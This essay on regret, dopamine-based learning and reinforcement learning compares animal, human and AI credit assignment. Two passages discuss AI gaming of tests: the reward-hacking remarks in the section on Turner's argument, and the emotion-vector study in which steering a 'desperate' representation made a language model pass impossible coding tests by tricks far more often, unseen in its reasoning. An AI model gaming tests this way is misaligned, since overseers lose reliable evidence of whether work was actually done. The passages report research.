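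If the first odour originally preceded every reward and the extra rewards double the total, the odour now precedes only half of the rewards in each group. The backward theory therefore predicts a weaker response in both groups. But licking and dopamine fell only in the group whose extra rewards came without warning. A temporal-difference model reproduced this difference. A commentary in the same journal, *What dopamine teaches depends on what the brain believes* (2025), said the results reaffirmed the prediction-error account.

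Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues (2026), in *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, replied that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly interchangeable. Since every reward in the second group still followed some odour, this would have protected what the mice had learned about the first one. The original model doesn't include this assumption, but the mice in Qian and colleagues' experiment learned about the second odour unusually quickly, which is some independent evidence for it.

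The same work reports a new test. Mice learned that either of two tones, A and B, preceded sugar half the time. The experimenters then removed the reward after A in one of three ways:

- The first group heard only A, without reward.
- The second group heard A without reward, mixed with rewarded trials of B.
- The third group heard only A for five days, and then only B, with rewards.

After that, neither tone brought a reward until the experimenters restored the original arrangement. The first group started licking to A again within a few trials, so they had evidently kept the memory. The second group relearned as slowly as they had first learned, and 40% never did. In the backward model, rewards that didn't follow A had erased the link. Suppressing dopamine when those rewards arrived prevented the erasure.

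The third group is the most informative. It relearned A slowly, even though the rewarded B trials came more than two days after it had stopped responding to A. Some prediction-error models explain the first group's result by assuming that a mouse treats "A without reward" as a new situation and keeps the old memory intact. If so, the third group should have kept its memory too, because it began with the same training.

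In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning* (2026), Burke, Taylor and colleagues trained two groups of 19 mice for about an hour a day. One group waited 60 seconds between trials and the other 600 seconds. The first group took an average of 94 trials to learn that a tone preceded sugar, and the second took 8.8. The total training time didn't differ significantly, so the mice learned about as quickly with a tenth as many trials. A temporal-difference model can match this if the researcher makes the learning rate $\alpha$ ten times larger for the second group, but the standard model doesn't predict that increase. The backward model, which updates at each reward, predicts that the learning rate scales with the time between rewards.

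Each theory now needs additional assumptions to explain one result. The backward theory must assume that mice confuse two odours, and the prediction-error theory must explain why later rewards erase an older memory. Most of the evidence for the backward theory comes from one laboratory.

Dopamine may have effects that neither theory includes. In *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026) reanalysed Qian and colleagues' recordings from 14 mice. On the last day of initial training, when the mice should have had little left to learn, they still licked more on trials where the cue produced more dopamine (an average correlation of 0.33). This suggests that dopamine can affect behaviour immediately as well as through learning, which makes licking a less reliable measure of what a mouse has learned. In *Dopamine transients do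 not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) found that artificial dopamine bursts in rats linked cues to the events that followed but didn't make the cues valuable.

### Gamblers who see what they rejected

The mice in these experiments received the same rewards whatever they did, so the experiments did not involve the comparison between actions that regret involves. *Counterfactual Thinking*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes a theory that imagining a better result prepares people for next time, often by causing regret that motivates them to improve.

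In *The Involvement of the Orbitofrontal Cortex in the Experience of Regret*, Camille, Coricelli and colleagues (2004) tested 18 healthy people and five patients with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes. Participants chose between two gambles and rated how they felt about the result. In some rounds they saw only the outcome of the gamble they had chosen, and in others they also saw what the rejected one would have paid.

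The rejected outcome strongly affected the healthy participants. A win of 50 could feel bad to them if the other gamble would have paid 200, and they also began to choose in ways that reduced future regret. The patients were pleased by wins and upset by losses, but they didn't report regret, and the rejected outcomes didn't influence their choices.

The damage removed both the feeling of regret and the change in behaviour, so this result doesn't show that people need to feel regret to learn from it, although it is often read that way. The patients may have failed to learn because they felt no regret, or the damage may have stopped them from comparing the outcomes, which would have left them with nothing to regret or learn from.

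Coricelli, Critchley and colleagues (2005), in *Regret and Its Avoidance*, scanned healthy volunteers during a similar task. They calculated regret as the better alternative minus the actual outcome, as *Decision-Making Dysfunctions of Counterfactuals in Depression* explains. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and two other regions rose with this difference. The volunteers increasingly avoided choices they might regret, and the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in emotion, became more active when they anticipated regret. Because the study measured regret by the size of the missed gain, the activity could reflect the comparison of outcomes, the feeling of regret or both.

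### Missed gains in an investment game

*Neural Signature of Fictive Learning Signals in a Sequential Investment Task* (Lohrenz, McCabe and colleagues, 2007) studied the comparison without relying on emotional ratings. Its 54 participants repeatedly chose how much of their money to invest in a market that followed historical prices. After each choice they saw how the price had moved, so they could work out what any other investment would have earned.

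Suppose someone with 100 invests 40 and the price rises by 10%. They gain 4 but would have gained 10 if they had invested everything, so they missed 6. Lohrenz and colleagues call this missed gain a *fictive error*. It affected how people changed their next investment, beyond the effect of their actual gains and losses, and it correlated with activity in the striatum, a region that receives much of the brain's dopamine. The participants therefore learned from outcomes they hadn't experienced. As in regret matching, the comparison is counterfactual in the strict sense, because one person's investment didn't affect the price.

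Researchers sometimes infer regret from such results without measuring it. In *More Negative FRN From Stopping Searches Too Late Than Too Early*, people decided when to stop a search and then learned whether they had stopped too early or too late. They stopped sooner after "too late" feedback and later after "too early" feedback. An electrical brain response was stronger after "too late", which the researchers interpreted as probably reflecting stronger regret. But the feedback showed people which way to adjust, so they could have corrected their behaviour without regretting anything.

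### Rats that look back

In *Behavioral and Neurophysiological Correlates of Regret in Rat Decision-Making on a Neuroeconomic Task*, Steiner and Redish (2014) trained four rats to run around a loop with four feeding sites, each offering a different flavour. At each site, the pitch of a tone indicated how long the rat would have to wait for food. The rat could wait or move on, and it had only an hour in total.

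The experimenters looked for times when a rat skipped an offer that was good by its own usual standards and then met a bad one at the next site. They compared these with two other situations that also ended in a bad offer. In one, the rat had accepted the earlier good offer, so it was unlucky but had made no mistake. In the other, the rat had correctly skipped the earlier offer because it was bad too.

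After skipping a good offer, rats more often paused and looked back towards the site they had left. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex and ventral striatum resembled the pattern for that site. The rats were more likely to accept the long wait in front of them and ate faster when the food came.

These results are good evidence that the rats represented the option they had passed up. It is less clear that they judged the choice to have been wrong. A rat that skipped a good offer had also left food behind, unlike a rat that had accepted it, and continued interest in that food could make it look back. Steiner and Redish defined regret as recognizing that another action would have turned out better, and Nedelisky (2014), in *Brother Rat?*, objected that this leaves out feeling bad about the decision. (The next section discusses whether regret requires a feeling.)

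People reacted differently in a virtual version of the task, with video clips or candy as rewards. According to *Vicarious Trial-and-Error Is Enhanced During Deliberation in Human Virtual Navigation*, they were less likely than in the control situations to accept a bad offer after skipping a good one. They also paused less, so neither behavior is a reliable sign of regret across species.

Accepting a bad offer immediately after a mistake also differs from learning to avoid the mistake. *Mice learn to avoid regret* draws this distinction and reports that 31 mice did a similar task for 70 days. The mice often accepted an offer and then gave up partway through the wait. Over several weeks they learned to take more time before accepting, so they changed their minds less often. They did this even when it didn't earn them more food, which is why the study describes them as avoiding regret. The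 mice might also have disliked wasted waiting for other reasons.

### When regret helps or harms learning

In *Learning From ‘What Might Have Been’* (2025), Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg tested whether the effect of regret depends on when it occurs. They had 176 people each pick fruit 60 times from three trees, which gave ripe fruit 70%, 50% and 20% of the time. Participants saw only the fruit they had picked. One group rated its regret after every rotten fruit in the first 30 picks, another did so in the last 30, and a control group was not asked about regret.

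The experimenters scored each person by adding up the probabilities of the trees they chose. Always picking the best tree scores 42, and picking at random scores 28 on average. The group with early questions scored 1.62 points lower than the control group, about an eighth of the difference between random and perfect choices. The group with late questions scored 0.69 points lower, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Early regret therefore seemed to lower people's scores, and late regret didn't raise them as Petrova and colleagues had predicted.

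Their explanation is that people imagine alternatives they know little about. In one of their models, each tree starts with one imaginary ripe fruit and one imaginary rotten one, so its estimated chance of giving ripe fruit is 50%. Whenever the chosen tree gives a rotten fruit, the model adds a fraction $\omega$ of a ripe fruit to the count for each other tree. With $\omega = 0.5$, the estimate for an untried tree rises to $1.5/2.5 = 60\%$. Even the best tree gives rotten fruit 30% of the time, so these additions repeatedly make worse trees look attractive.

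This model fitted the choices of 74 of the 120 people in the two regret groups better than a model without imagined fruit did. People with a higher $\omega$ reported somewhat more regret (a correlation of 0.24) and chose worse trees (−0.39). The fitted $\omega$ was also higher in the group with early questions.

However, the control group was asked no questions, so interrupting people after every failure might have hurt their learning regardless of what the questions were about. The experiment also didn't directly test whether early questions were worse than late ones, and its two estimates are close enough that the difference could be due to chance.

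Regret can also lead people to abandon a good strategy. In a card game from *Once bitten, twice shy*, the best plan was to stop after five cards. People who had not experienced regret before stopped after about six. Those who had turned over more, and 56% of them lost by turning over eight. They avoided the decision that preceded the bad outcome, even though it was close to the best one. REINFORCE makes the same error when bad luck follows a good action, but it averages over many runs, while these people changed their strategy after very little experience.

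The clearest evidence that regret has a benefit comes from children. *Do Children Who Experience Regret Make Better Decisions?* (O'Connor, McCormack and Feeney, 2014) reports four experiments with 326 children. The children chose one of two boxes, saw their prize and then saw a better one in the other box. Among six- and seven-year-olds, those who reported feeling worse after seeing the better prize were more likely to choose the other box when they faced the same choice again. Differences in age, verbal ability and memory didn't explain this.

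### Separating the comparison from the feeling

These studies provide much better evidence that people and animals compare outcomes than that the resulting feeling changes what they learn.

| Experiment | Evidence of a comparison | Evidence of feeling | Did the two vary separately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamblers with orbitofrontal damage | Rejected outcomes changed healthy people's choices but not patients' | Ratings | No, patients lacked both effects |
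| Brain scans of gamblers | Activity rose with the missed gain | Only indirect | No, the measure of regret was the missed gain |
| Investment game | Missed gains changed the next investment | None | Feeling wasn't measured |
| Rats at feeding sites | Brain activity represented the skipped site | None | Feeling wasn't measured |
| Fruit picking | A model with imagined outcomes fitted choices better | Ratings | No, questions about regret also prompt people to imagine alternatives |
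| Children and boxes | All the children saw the better prize | Ratings | In part |

The experiment with boxes comes closest to separating the effect of regret from the effect of information, because every child had the same information and only some reported feeling worse. But the experimenters couldn't control which children felt regret. Those who did may have compared the prizes more carefully, and that comparison could have caused both the regret and the better choice.

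Changing what people pay attention to doesn't solve the problem. In *What you see is what you regret*, Petrova, Madibekov and colleagues (2026) found that people reported more regret when some of the available options were highlighted. But the highlighting presumably also made them more likely to compare those options with the one they had chosen.

Another approach uses computer vision to rate the emotion on people's faces when they see the results of the gamble they chose and the option they rejected. Researchers can then use a learning model to test whether stronger expressions accompany faster updating of expectations about the rejected option, a different valuation of the outcome, or more exploration. This method measures emotion on every trial without interrupting the task. But a larger surprise might produce both a stronger expression and a larger update, so a correlation wouldn't show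 that the emotion caused the learning.

A more direct experiment would show all participants the same alternatives and change only how they felt about them, for example by teaching half the participants to calm themselves after seeing a missed gain. If both groups remembered the alternatives equally well but learned differently, the feeling would be the likely reason for the difference.

### Learning from unseen cues

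If learning doesn't require a reportable evaluation, people should be able to learn from cues they don't know they have seen. Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008) tested this with 20 people in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*. On each trial, they briefly flashed a symbol between other images that hid it. Participants then chose between a safe response, which paid nothing, and a risky one, which won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and paid nothing after a third.

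Participants gradually took the risk more often after the winning symbol than after the losing one. In a later test, they could tell the hidden symbols apart no better than chance. Activity in the striatum correlated with the prediction errors of a reinforcement learning model. Only the symbols were hidden, so the experiment concerns learning without awareness of the cue. It does not test whether people can learn without feeling, because participants saw every win and loss and could have had feelings about them.

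Its conclusion depends on the test of awareness. A person who glimpsed the symbol on one trial in ten and guessed on the rest would score about 55% on a test with two options. Over 60 questions, scores typically vary by chance by about 6.5 percentage points in either direction, so the test would usually miss these glimpses. They could still be enough for the person to learn which symbol wins.

Later experiments suggest that this matters. *Cue Discriminability Predicts Instrumental Conditioning* (Reber, Samimizad and Mormann, 2018) found that learning depended on how well people could tell the cues apart. *Evidence That Instrumental Conditioning Requires Conscious Awareness in Humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) used a similar task and found that people learned when they could see the cues but not when they couldn't. Its statistical analysis supported an absence of learning, rather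 than just failing to detect learning because there was too little data. The original result is therefore weak evidence that people can learn which action to take from cues they never consciously see.

### Habits in people with amnesia

Evidence from amnesia is stronger. In these studies patients see the cues and the results normally, but they can't remember the training afterwards.

Knowlton, Mangels and Squire (1996), in *A Neostriatal Habit Learning System in Humans*, had people predict rain or sunshine from combinations of cards. Each card was only partly reliable, so memorizing single trials helped little. Patients with amnesia learned the task normally but remembered very little about the training. Patients with Parkinson's disease, which destroys dopamine neurons, remembered the training but didn't learn to predict the weather.

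Not every later study found normal learning. In *Impaired Probabilistic Category Learning in Hypoxic Subjects with Hippocampal Damage*, Hopkins, Myers and colleagues (2004) found that patients whose memory loss came from a lack of oxygen performed worse than healthy people. One possible reason is that some of the patients had damage elsewhere in the brain. Another is that healthy people solve the task partly by remembering useful combinations of cards.

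*Robust Habit Learning in the Absence of Awareness and Independent of the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Bayley, Frascino and Squire, 2005) describes two patients whose medial temporal lobe damage was so extensive that they could not form new conscious memories. The patients saw eight pairs of objects, one pair at a time, and had to pick the correct object from each. Healthy people learn this within a few sessions. The patients needed many weeks, but they eventually chose correctly most of the time, even though at the start of each session they couldn't describe the task, the instructions or the objects.

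Their learning was inflexible. When the experimenters changed the format and mixed all the objects together, the patients could no longer pick out the correct ones. Healthy people can do this because they know which objects are correct and can use that knowledge in a new task.

The patients kept the improved behaviour without any record they could consult or report, whereas a Reflexion agent improves only through its written reflections. With only two patients, the experiment can't show how common this ability is, but it does show that people can learn from feedback over months without being able to recall or explain what they learned.

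It doesn't show that the patients learned without feeling. They knew at the time whether each choice was right, and they may have been pleased or annoyed. Forgetting that reaction minutes later wouldn't have stopped it from affecting what they learned.

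## Learning without felt or reportable self-evaluation

The patients with amnesia improved at their task without being able to say what they had learned. Most reinforcement learning agents have even less access to their own learning, because the part that chooses actions never receives as input the evaluation used to adjust it.

### Four kinds of evaluation

| Evaluation | What it requires | Example |
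|---|---|---|
| Computed | Something calculates how good or bad an action was | A training program gives an action an advantage of −0.58 |
| Available | The agent's own later processing can use the result | A network receives its last reward as an input |
| Reportable | The agent can state the judgement and reason with it | An agent writes that it searched the wrong desk |
| Felt | The agent has a pleasant or unpleasant experience | A person winces at the memory of a mistake |

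An agent that has one kind of self-evaluation doesn't necessarily have another. For example, a language model can write that it regrets an error. That is a reportable evaluation, but it doesn't show that the model feels anything.

### What the policy keeps

In a standard policy gradient design, a training program calculates the credit for each action and uses it to change the policy's weights. The credit isn't one of the policy's inputs, so this evaluation isn't available to the policy.

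In the coin example with the baseline subtracted, the probability of A fell to 28% whether the agent picked A and saw tails or picked B and saw heads. The training program penalized A in the first case and rewarded B in the second, but the two updates produce exactly the same policy, so no one could tell from the policy which update happened.

A value learner keeps a little more information about its past, because it uses its value estimates whenever it acts. But an estimate of −4 doesn't show whether it came from one large loss or many small ones. Even the language models that could describe their trained tendencies weren't recalling particular runs.

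### Reward as an update

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward changes a network so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. He proposes replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater" for this reason. People often describe a reinforcement learning agent as wanting reward, which he argues confuses what training does with what the trained agent pursues.

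Suppose a trainer presses a button to reward a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The resulting updates strengthen whatever led the robot to do this, such as recognizing rubbish and grabbing it. Later the robot learns that the button causes the updates. Turner argues that it would still have no reason to press the button, because training has never strengthened decisions aimed at getting the button pressed. A robot that cared about clearing rubbish might even avoid pressing the button, since doing so would train it to press buttons instead.

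One objection is that training selects agents that earn high rewards, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies the reward. If the robot earns a reward exactly when rubbish reaches the bin, an agent that aims for the bin does as well as one that aims for the reward.

Turner added in 2023 that the essay covers model-free policy gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. According to the forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer Gwern disputed the essay and holds that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Planning agents are the clearest case, because a program that predicts the reward from each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction is optimizing predicted reward.

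Turner also acknowledges that convergence theorems guarantee a reward-maximizing policy under some conditions. If a drug on the other side of the world carried a huge reward, the agent would travel there to take it after enough value updates. But he argues that the theorems require the agent to explore everything, which no agent could do in the real world.

Language models complicate the argument because their earlier training includes text about rewards. They might therefore start with thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen, and Turner says he had not analysed this case. Reward hacking doesn't settle whether a model seeks reward, because a model that copies the expected outputs into its program may be seeking reward or repeating what worked before.

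The update rules in REINFORCE and PPO don't require the policy to represent reward or care about it. This doesn't settle what a particular trained agent pursues, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Agents that see their past rewards

Meta-reinforcement learning trains a network on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. At each step, the network receives the current state and its last action and reward, and it has an internal memory that lasts for the run. An ordinary training program adjusts the weights across many runs. After training, the weights stay fixed and the network adapts through its memory alone.

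Suppose that in each run, one of two levers pays 1 on 90% of pulls and the other on 10%, and chance decides which is which. The agent pulls the left lever and gets nothing. The probability that left is the better lever falls from 50% to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.1}{0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.9} = 10\%$$

A well-trained network therefore switches to the right lever, which now has an 82% chance of giving a reward. It doesn't need to calculate these probabilities explicitly, because training rewarded this response.

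Here the result of the action is available to the agent's later processing. The agent couldn't adapt if an experimenter hid the reward input, and it would lose the correction if its memory were cleared. It still can't report its evaluation, because this network can only choose levers. A language model that reads an error message in its prompt and changes its next attempt adapts in a similar way, but it can also describe the error.

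### Deleting the wrong file

Suppose an agent has to free space on a shared drive. It finds two files with similar names, assumes one is an old copy and deletes it. The next day, a colleague complains that the deleted file was the only copy of a year's data. Four different agents could make this mistake.

A value learner starts with an estimate of 2 for deleting at once and 1 for comparing the files first. The complaint counts as a reward of −10. One-step learning might assign this penalty to whatever the agent did just before the complaint, so assume the training program assigns it to the deletion. With a learning rate of 0.5, the estimate for deleting becomes $2 + 0.5 \times (-10-2) = -4$, so next time the agent compares the files first. If the agent stores its estimates in a table, the correction applies only to that exact state, and it would have to make the mistake again to learn the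 same thing about two files with other names.

A policy gradient model starts with a 60% probability of deleting at once and a 40% probability of comparing. With a learning rate of 0.1, a credit of −1 lowers the probability of deleting at once to about 58%. It would take many more runs to make the mistake rare. If the model is in use with fixed weights, the complaint doesn't change its policy until someone trains the model on it.

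An agent that writes reflections might note that it judged a file by its name and should have compared the contents. It can apply this lesson on its next attempt, and to folders and databases as well as files. But its later prompts may not include the lesson, and the diagnosis may be wrong.

A person who deletes a colleague's file may remember the file, understand what the colleague lost, look for a backup and apologize. They may also learn too much from the episode and refuse to delete anything for months.

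| | Value learner | Policy gradient model | Agent that writes reflections | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of correction | One penalty can be enough in the same state | Usually many runs | Next attempt, if it reads the note | Often immediate |
| Transfer to unlike cases | None with a table | Depends on which cases the network treats as similar | Good if the lesson is general and correct | Often good, sometimes too broad |
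| Telling error from bad luck | By averaging over many runs | By averaging, or with a baseline that includes luck | Can examine the log | Can recall what they knew at the time |
| Repair of the harm | Only if it has learned to restore files | Possible while the task continues | Possible, and a note can prompt it later | Can restore the file, ask for help and apologize |
| Anticipation of regret | The expected penalty lowers the estimate | The action becomes less likely | Can write a warning about the loss | Can imagine how bad they would feel |
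| Answering for the act | Can't explain it | Can write an explanation, but keeps no record of the run | Can cite its notes, which may be wrong | Can explain, accept blame and make amends |

### What feeling would change

If the policy gradient model felt a pang whenever the training program penalized it, and nothing else about it changed, its probability of deleting the file immediately would still fall only from 60% to 58%. The model would still have no memory of the file, no information about whether a backup existed and no explanation of why its choice was wrong.

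| Difference from a person | What the simpler agents lack | Would it remain if feeling were added? |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | A memory of the case, or a larger update | Yes |
| Transfer | Knowledge of what the cases have in common | Yes |
| Error or luck | Causal knowledge and a record of what the agent knew | Yes |
| Repair | Memory of the harm, and the means to undo it | Yes, although feeling might supply a motive |
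| Anticipated regret | A way to predict outcomes and, for felt regret, a feeling to predict | Partly |
| Answering for the act | Memory, reasons and an understanding of who was harmed | Partly, if a sincere apology requires feeling |

A feeling could help indirectly, for example by making the agent dwell on a mistake or change more after it, but a program can do both without feeling. Dix and Kefalidou's card player learned more from avoidable losses because its code multiplied the penalty. The experiments on people don't show how much the feeling contributes beyond the comparison that accompanies it.

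The ability to tell error from bad luck is especially hard to attribute to feeling. Suppose the agent checked that a backup existed before deleting the file, and the backup turned out to be damaged. Deleting the file was a reasonable choice, but a simple learner receives the same −10. Recognizing that the choice was reasonable requires knowledge of the backup and of what the agent could have known, and a person with that knowledge might still feel terrible.

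### Emotions as temporal-difference assessments

Broekens (2018), in *A Temporal Difference Reinforcement Learning Theory of Emotion*, proposes a much closer connection between learning and emotion. The theory holds that all emotions are manifestations of temporal-difference errors:

- Joy or distress is a positive or negative error about the present.
- Hope or fear is the anticipation of such an error, so it requires a model of what may happen next.
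- Disappointment is the negative error that follows when the agent had expected too much.
- Guilt reflects a lower motivation to repeat an act that harmed someone else.

In the file example, the colleague's anger would communicate a negative error to the person who deleted the file. Guilt would be the sign that this person had become less inclined to do it again. (The regret formula that Broekens and Dai tested in a maze extends the same theory.)

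Broekens argues from three similarities between emotions and temporal-difference errors. Both arise when a situation changes for better or worse, alter later behaviour, and help an agent do well over the long run. The errors also fit emotions better than rewards or values do. Someone whose fortune falls from one million to half a million feels very different from someone who has just won their first half million, although both have the same amount.

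The theory also accounts for getting used to good things. A smile in return for flowers produces a smaller error each time, as the juice did when the monkeys learned to expect it, so the pleasure fades. If a later gift gets no smile, the error is negative and the giver feels hurt.

In simulations of an agent walking along a slippery cliff, Broekens and colleagues calculated fear from anticipated errors. The calculated fear was stronger when the agent assumed less control over its actions, imagined more possible futures or was closer to the edge. These patterns match findings about people, which supports the formula as a model of when fear occurs, but a system that feels nothing could show the same patterns. The theory also excludes some apparent counterexamples by definition, including surprise and rage, which some other theories count as emotions.

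Broekens denies that reinforcement learning machines feel anything. He argues that they only simulate emotions, and that simulating weather doesn't create rain. The comparison is only partly apt, because a learning program calculates a real temporal-difference error and really changes its behaviour. If the program has no emotions, it must lack something else, perhaps the experience or the basis in bodily sensations that Broekens's definition of emotion requires. So even a theory that ties emotion this closely to learning doesn't imply that every system with a temporal-difference error has emotions.

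He also writes that the anticipated adjustment, not fear itself, drives behaviour, and that fear is how that adjustment shows itself. On this view, an unfeeling program that made all the same adjustments would behave the same way.

### Regret as feeling bad

Many philosophers define regret more narrowly than learning theory does. Nedelisky gives the example of someone who discovers a shortcut to a restaurant that would have saved ten minutes on every previous walk. They recognize that their old route was worse and switch to the new one, but they may just laugh about it rather than regret it.

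*The ‘constitutive thought’ of regret* argues that the thought the philosopher Bernard Williams described as roughly "how much better if it had been otherwise" is regret only if it is at least slightly painful. The paper notes that decision theorists sometimes use "regret" for the belief that an earlier decision was a mistake, with no feeling involved.

Richardson (2025), in *An encompassing account of regret*, likewise separates the emotion of regret from the judgement that something is regrettable. Richardson defines regret as discomfort at how things are or will be, when they seem worse than another possibility in light of something the person values. Valuing something, in this account, means being emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it. A penalty of −10 for deleting a file therefore doesn't show that the agent regrets the loss, because the penalty changes the policy whether or not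 the agent values the data or the colleague.

These definitions don't prove that machines lack feelings. They show that calculating regret isn't enough to establish the emotion.

### Regret without fault

Williams also described a lorry driver who drives safely but hits a child who runs into the road. The driver has done nothing wrong, so guilt would be out of place. Yet most people would expect him to feel something that a bystander wouldn't, because he hit the child. Williams called this feeling *agent-regret*.

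Regret can differ from credit assignment. Suppose a driver has an accident after choosing between two routes that carried the same tiny risk of one. Neither choice had an advantage over the other, so he has no reason to prefer the second route in future. He may still regret his choice, because the second route would have avoided the accident that day.

The philosopher Daniel Jacobson argues that the function of regret is to make people change their policies. Feeling bad about an unforeseeable accident can't do that, so he doesn't count it as fitting regret. Richardson replies that people often feel terrible about a mistake and then do nothing, and that sometimes there is no policy to change. Regret may have several functions, or none that defines it.

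If Richardson is right, an agent could assign credit perfectly and still lack something that people consider appropriate after causing harm. Jacobson ties regret more closely to learning but still treats it as an emotion. Williams also expected agent-regret to lead to an attempt to make amends, although the philosopher Jay Wallace doubts that this applies to the driver. A policy update only makes an agent less likely to repeat the act, which is different from making amends.

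### Emotion-like representations in language models

Language models have internal representations of emotions, and some of these affect what the models do. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) studied these representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They chose 171 emotion words, including "regretful" and "remorseful", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions to get an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity associated with that emotion.

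In one task, the model had to write a program that met an impossible speed requirement. The "desperate" vector became more active as the model's attempts failed, and less active after the model found a trick that passed the tests. The researchers then added or subtracted vectors while the model worked on seven impossible programming tasks. Going from strongly subtracting the "desperate" vector to strongly adding it raised the rate of reward hacking from about 5% to about 70%. The same change with the "calm" vector lowered the rate from about 65% to about 10%.

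The first result suggests that the model represents something about how badly the task is going, and the second shows that such a representation can change its next choice. This is evidence of an available evaluation, one of the four kinds, but it may not be reportable. When the researchers added "desperate" on one task, the model cheated more often, but its written reasoning showed no clear sign of desperation.

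Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that the model feels anything. The emotion vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as to the model's own situation. They mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the next few words, whereas a person who receives terrible news usually stays sad for some time. But the model could bring the same emotion back by rereading earlier text, and the researchers may have missed a more lasting state. Adding a vector changes behaviour without changing any weights, so these experiments don't test whether emotion vectors affect what a model learns from a mistake.

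*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that such results have another explanation. Human writing contains detailed information about how emotions relate to one another and to behaviour. A model that learns to predict this writing could pick up that information without having emotions. Changing its representation of fear would still change its output, because the model uses that representation to predict text.

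Research on regret faces a similar problem. *The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) had models answer from false information, then gave them hints and correct evidence. It counted a response as regret if the model explicitly acknowledged its first error, and examined the model's internal activity at the words expressing that regret. This method can show how a model represents an admission of error, but its definition of regret doesn't require any feeling.

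According to *Functional Emotion Without Character*, evidence for emotions that belong to the model would have to track the model's own history and circumstances in ways that its training text doesn't fully explain. An experimenter could show a model the same record of a deleted file twice, once as its own mistake and once as another agent's. If the model's internal activity and later choices differed, the experimenter would still need to rule out that the model was imitating how people write about their own mistakes. Even a convincing difference would show only that the model treats its own errors differently, not that the difference feels like anything to the model.
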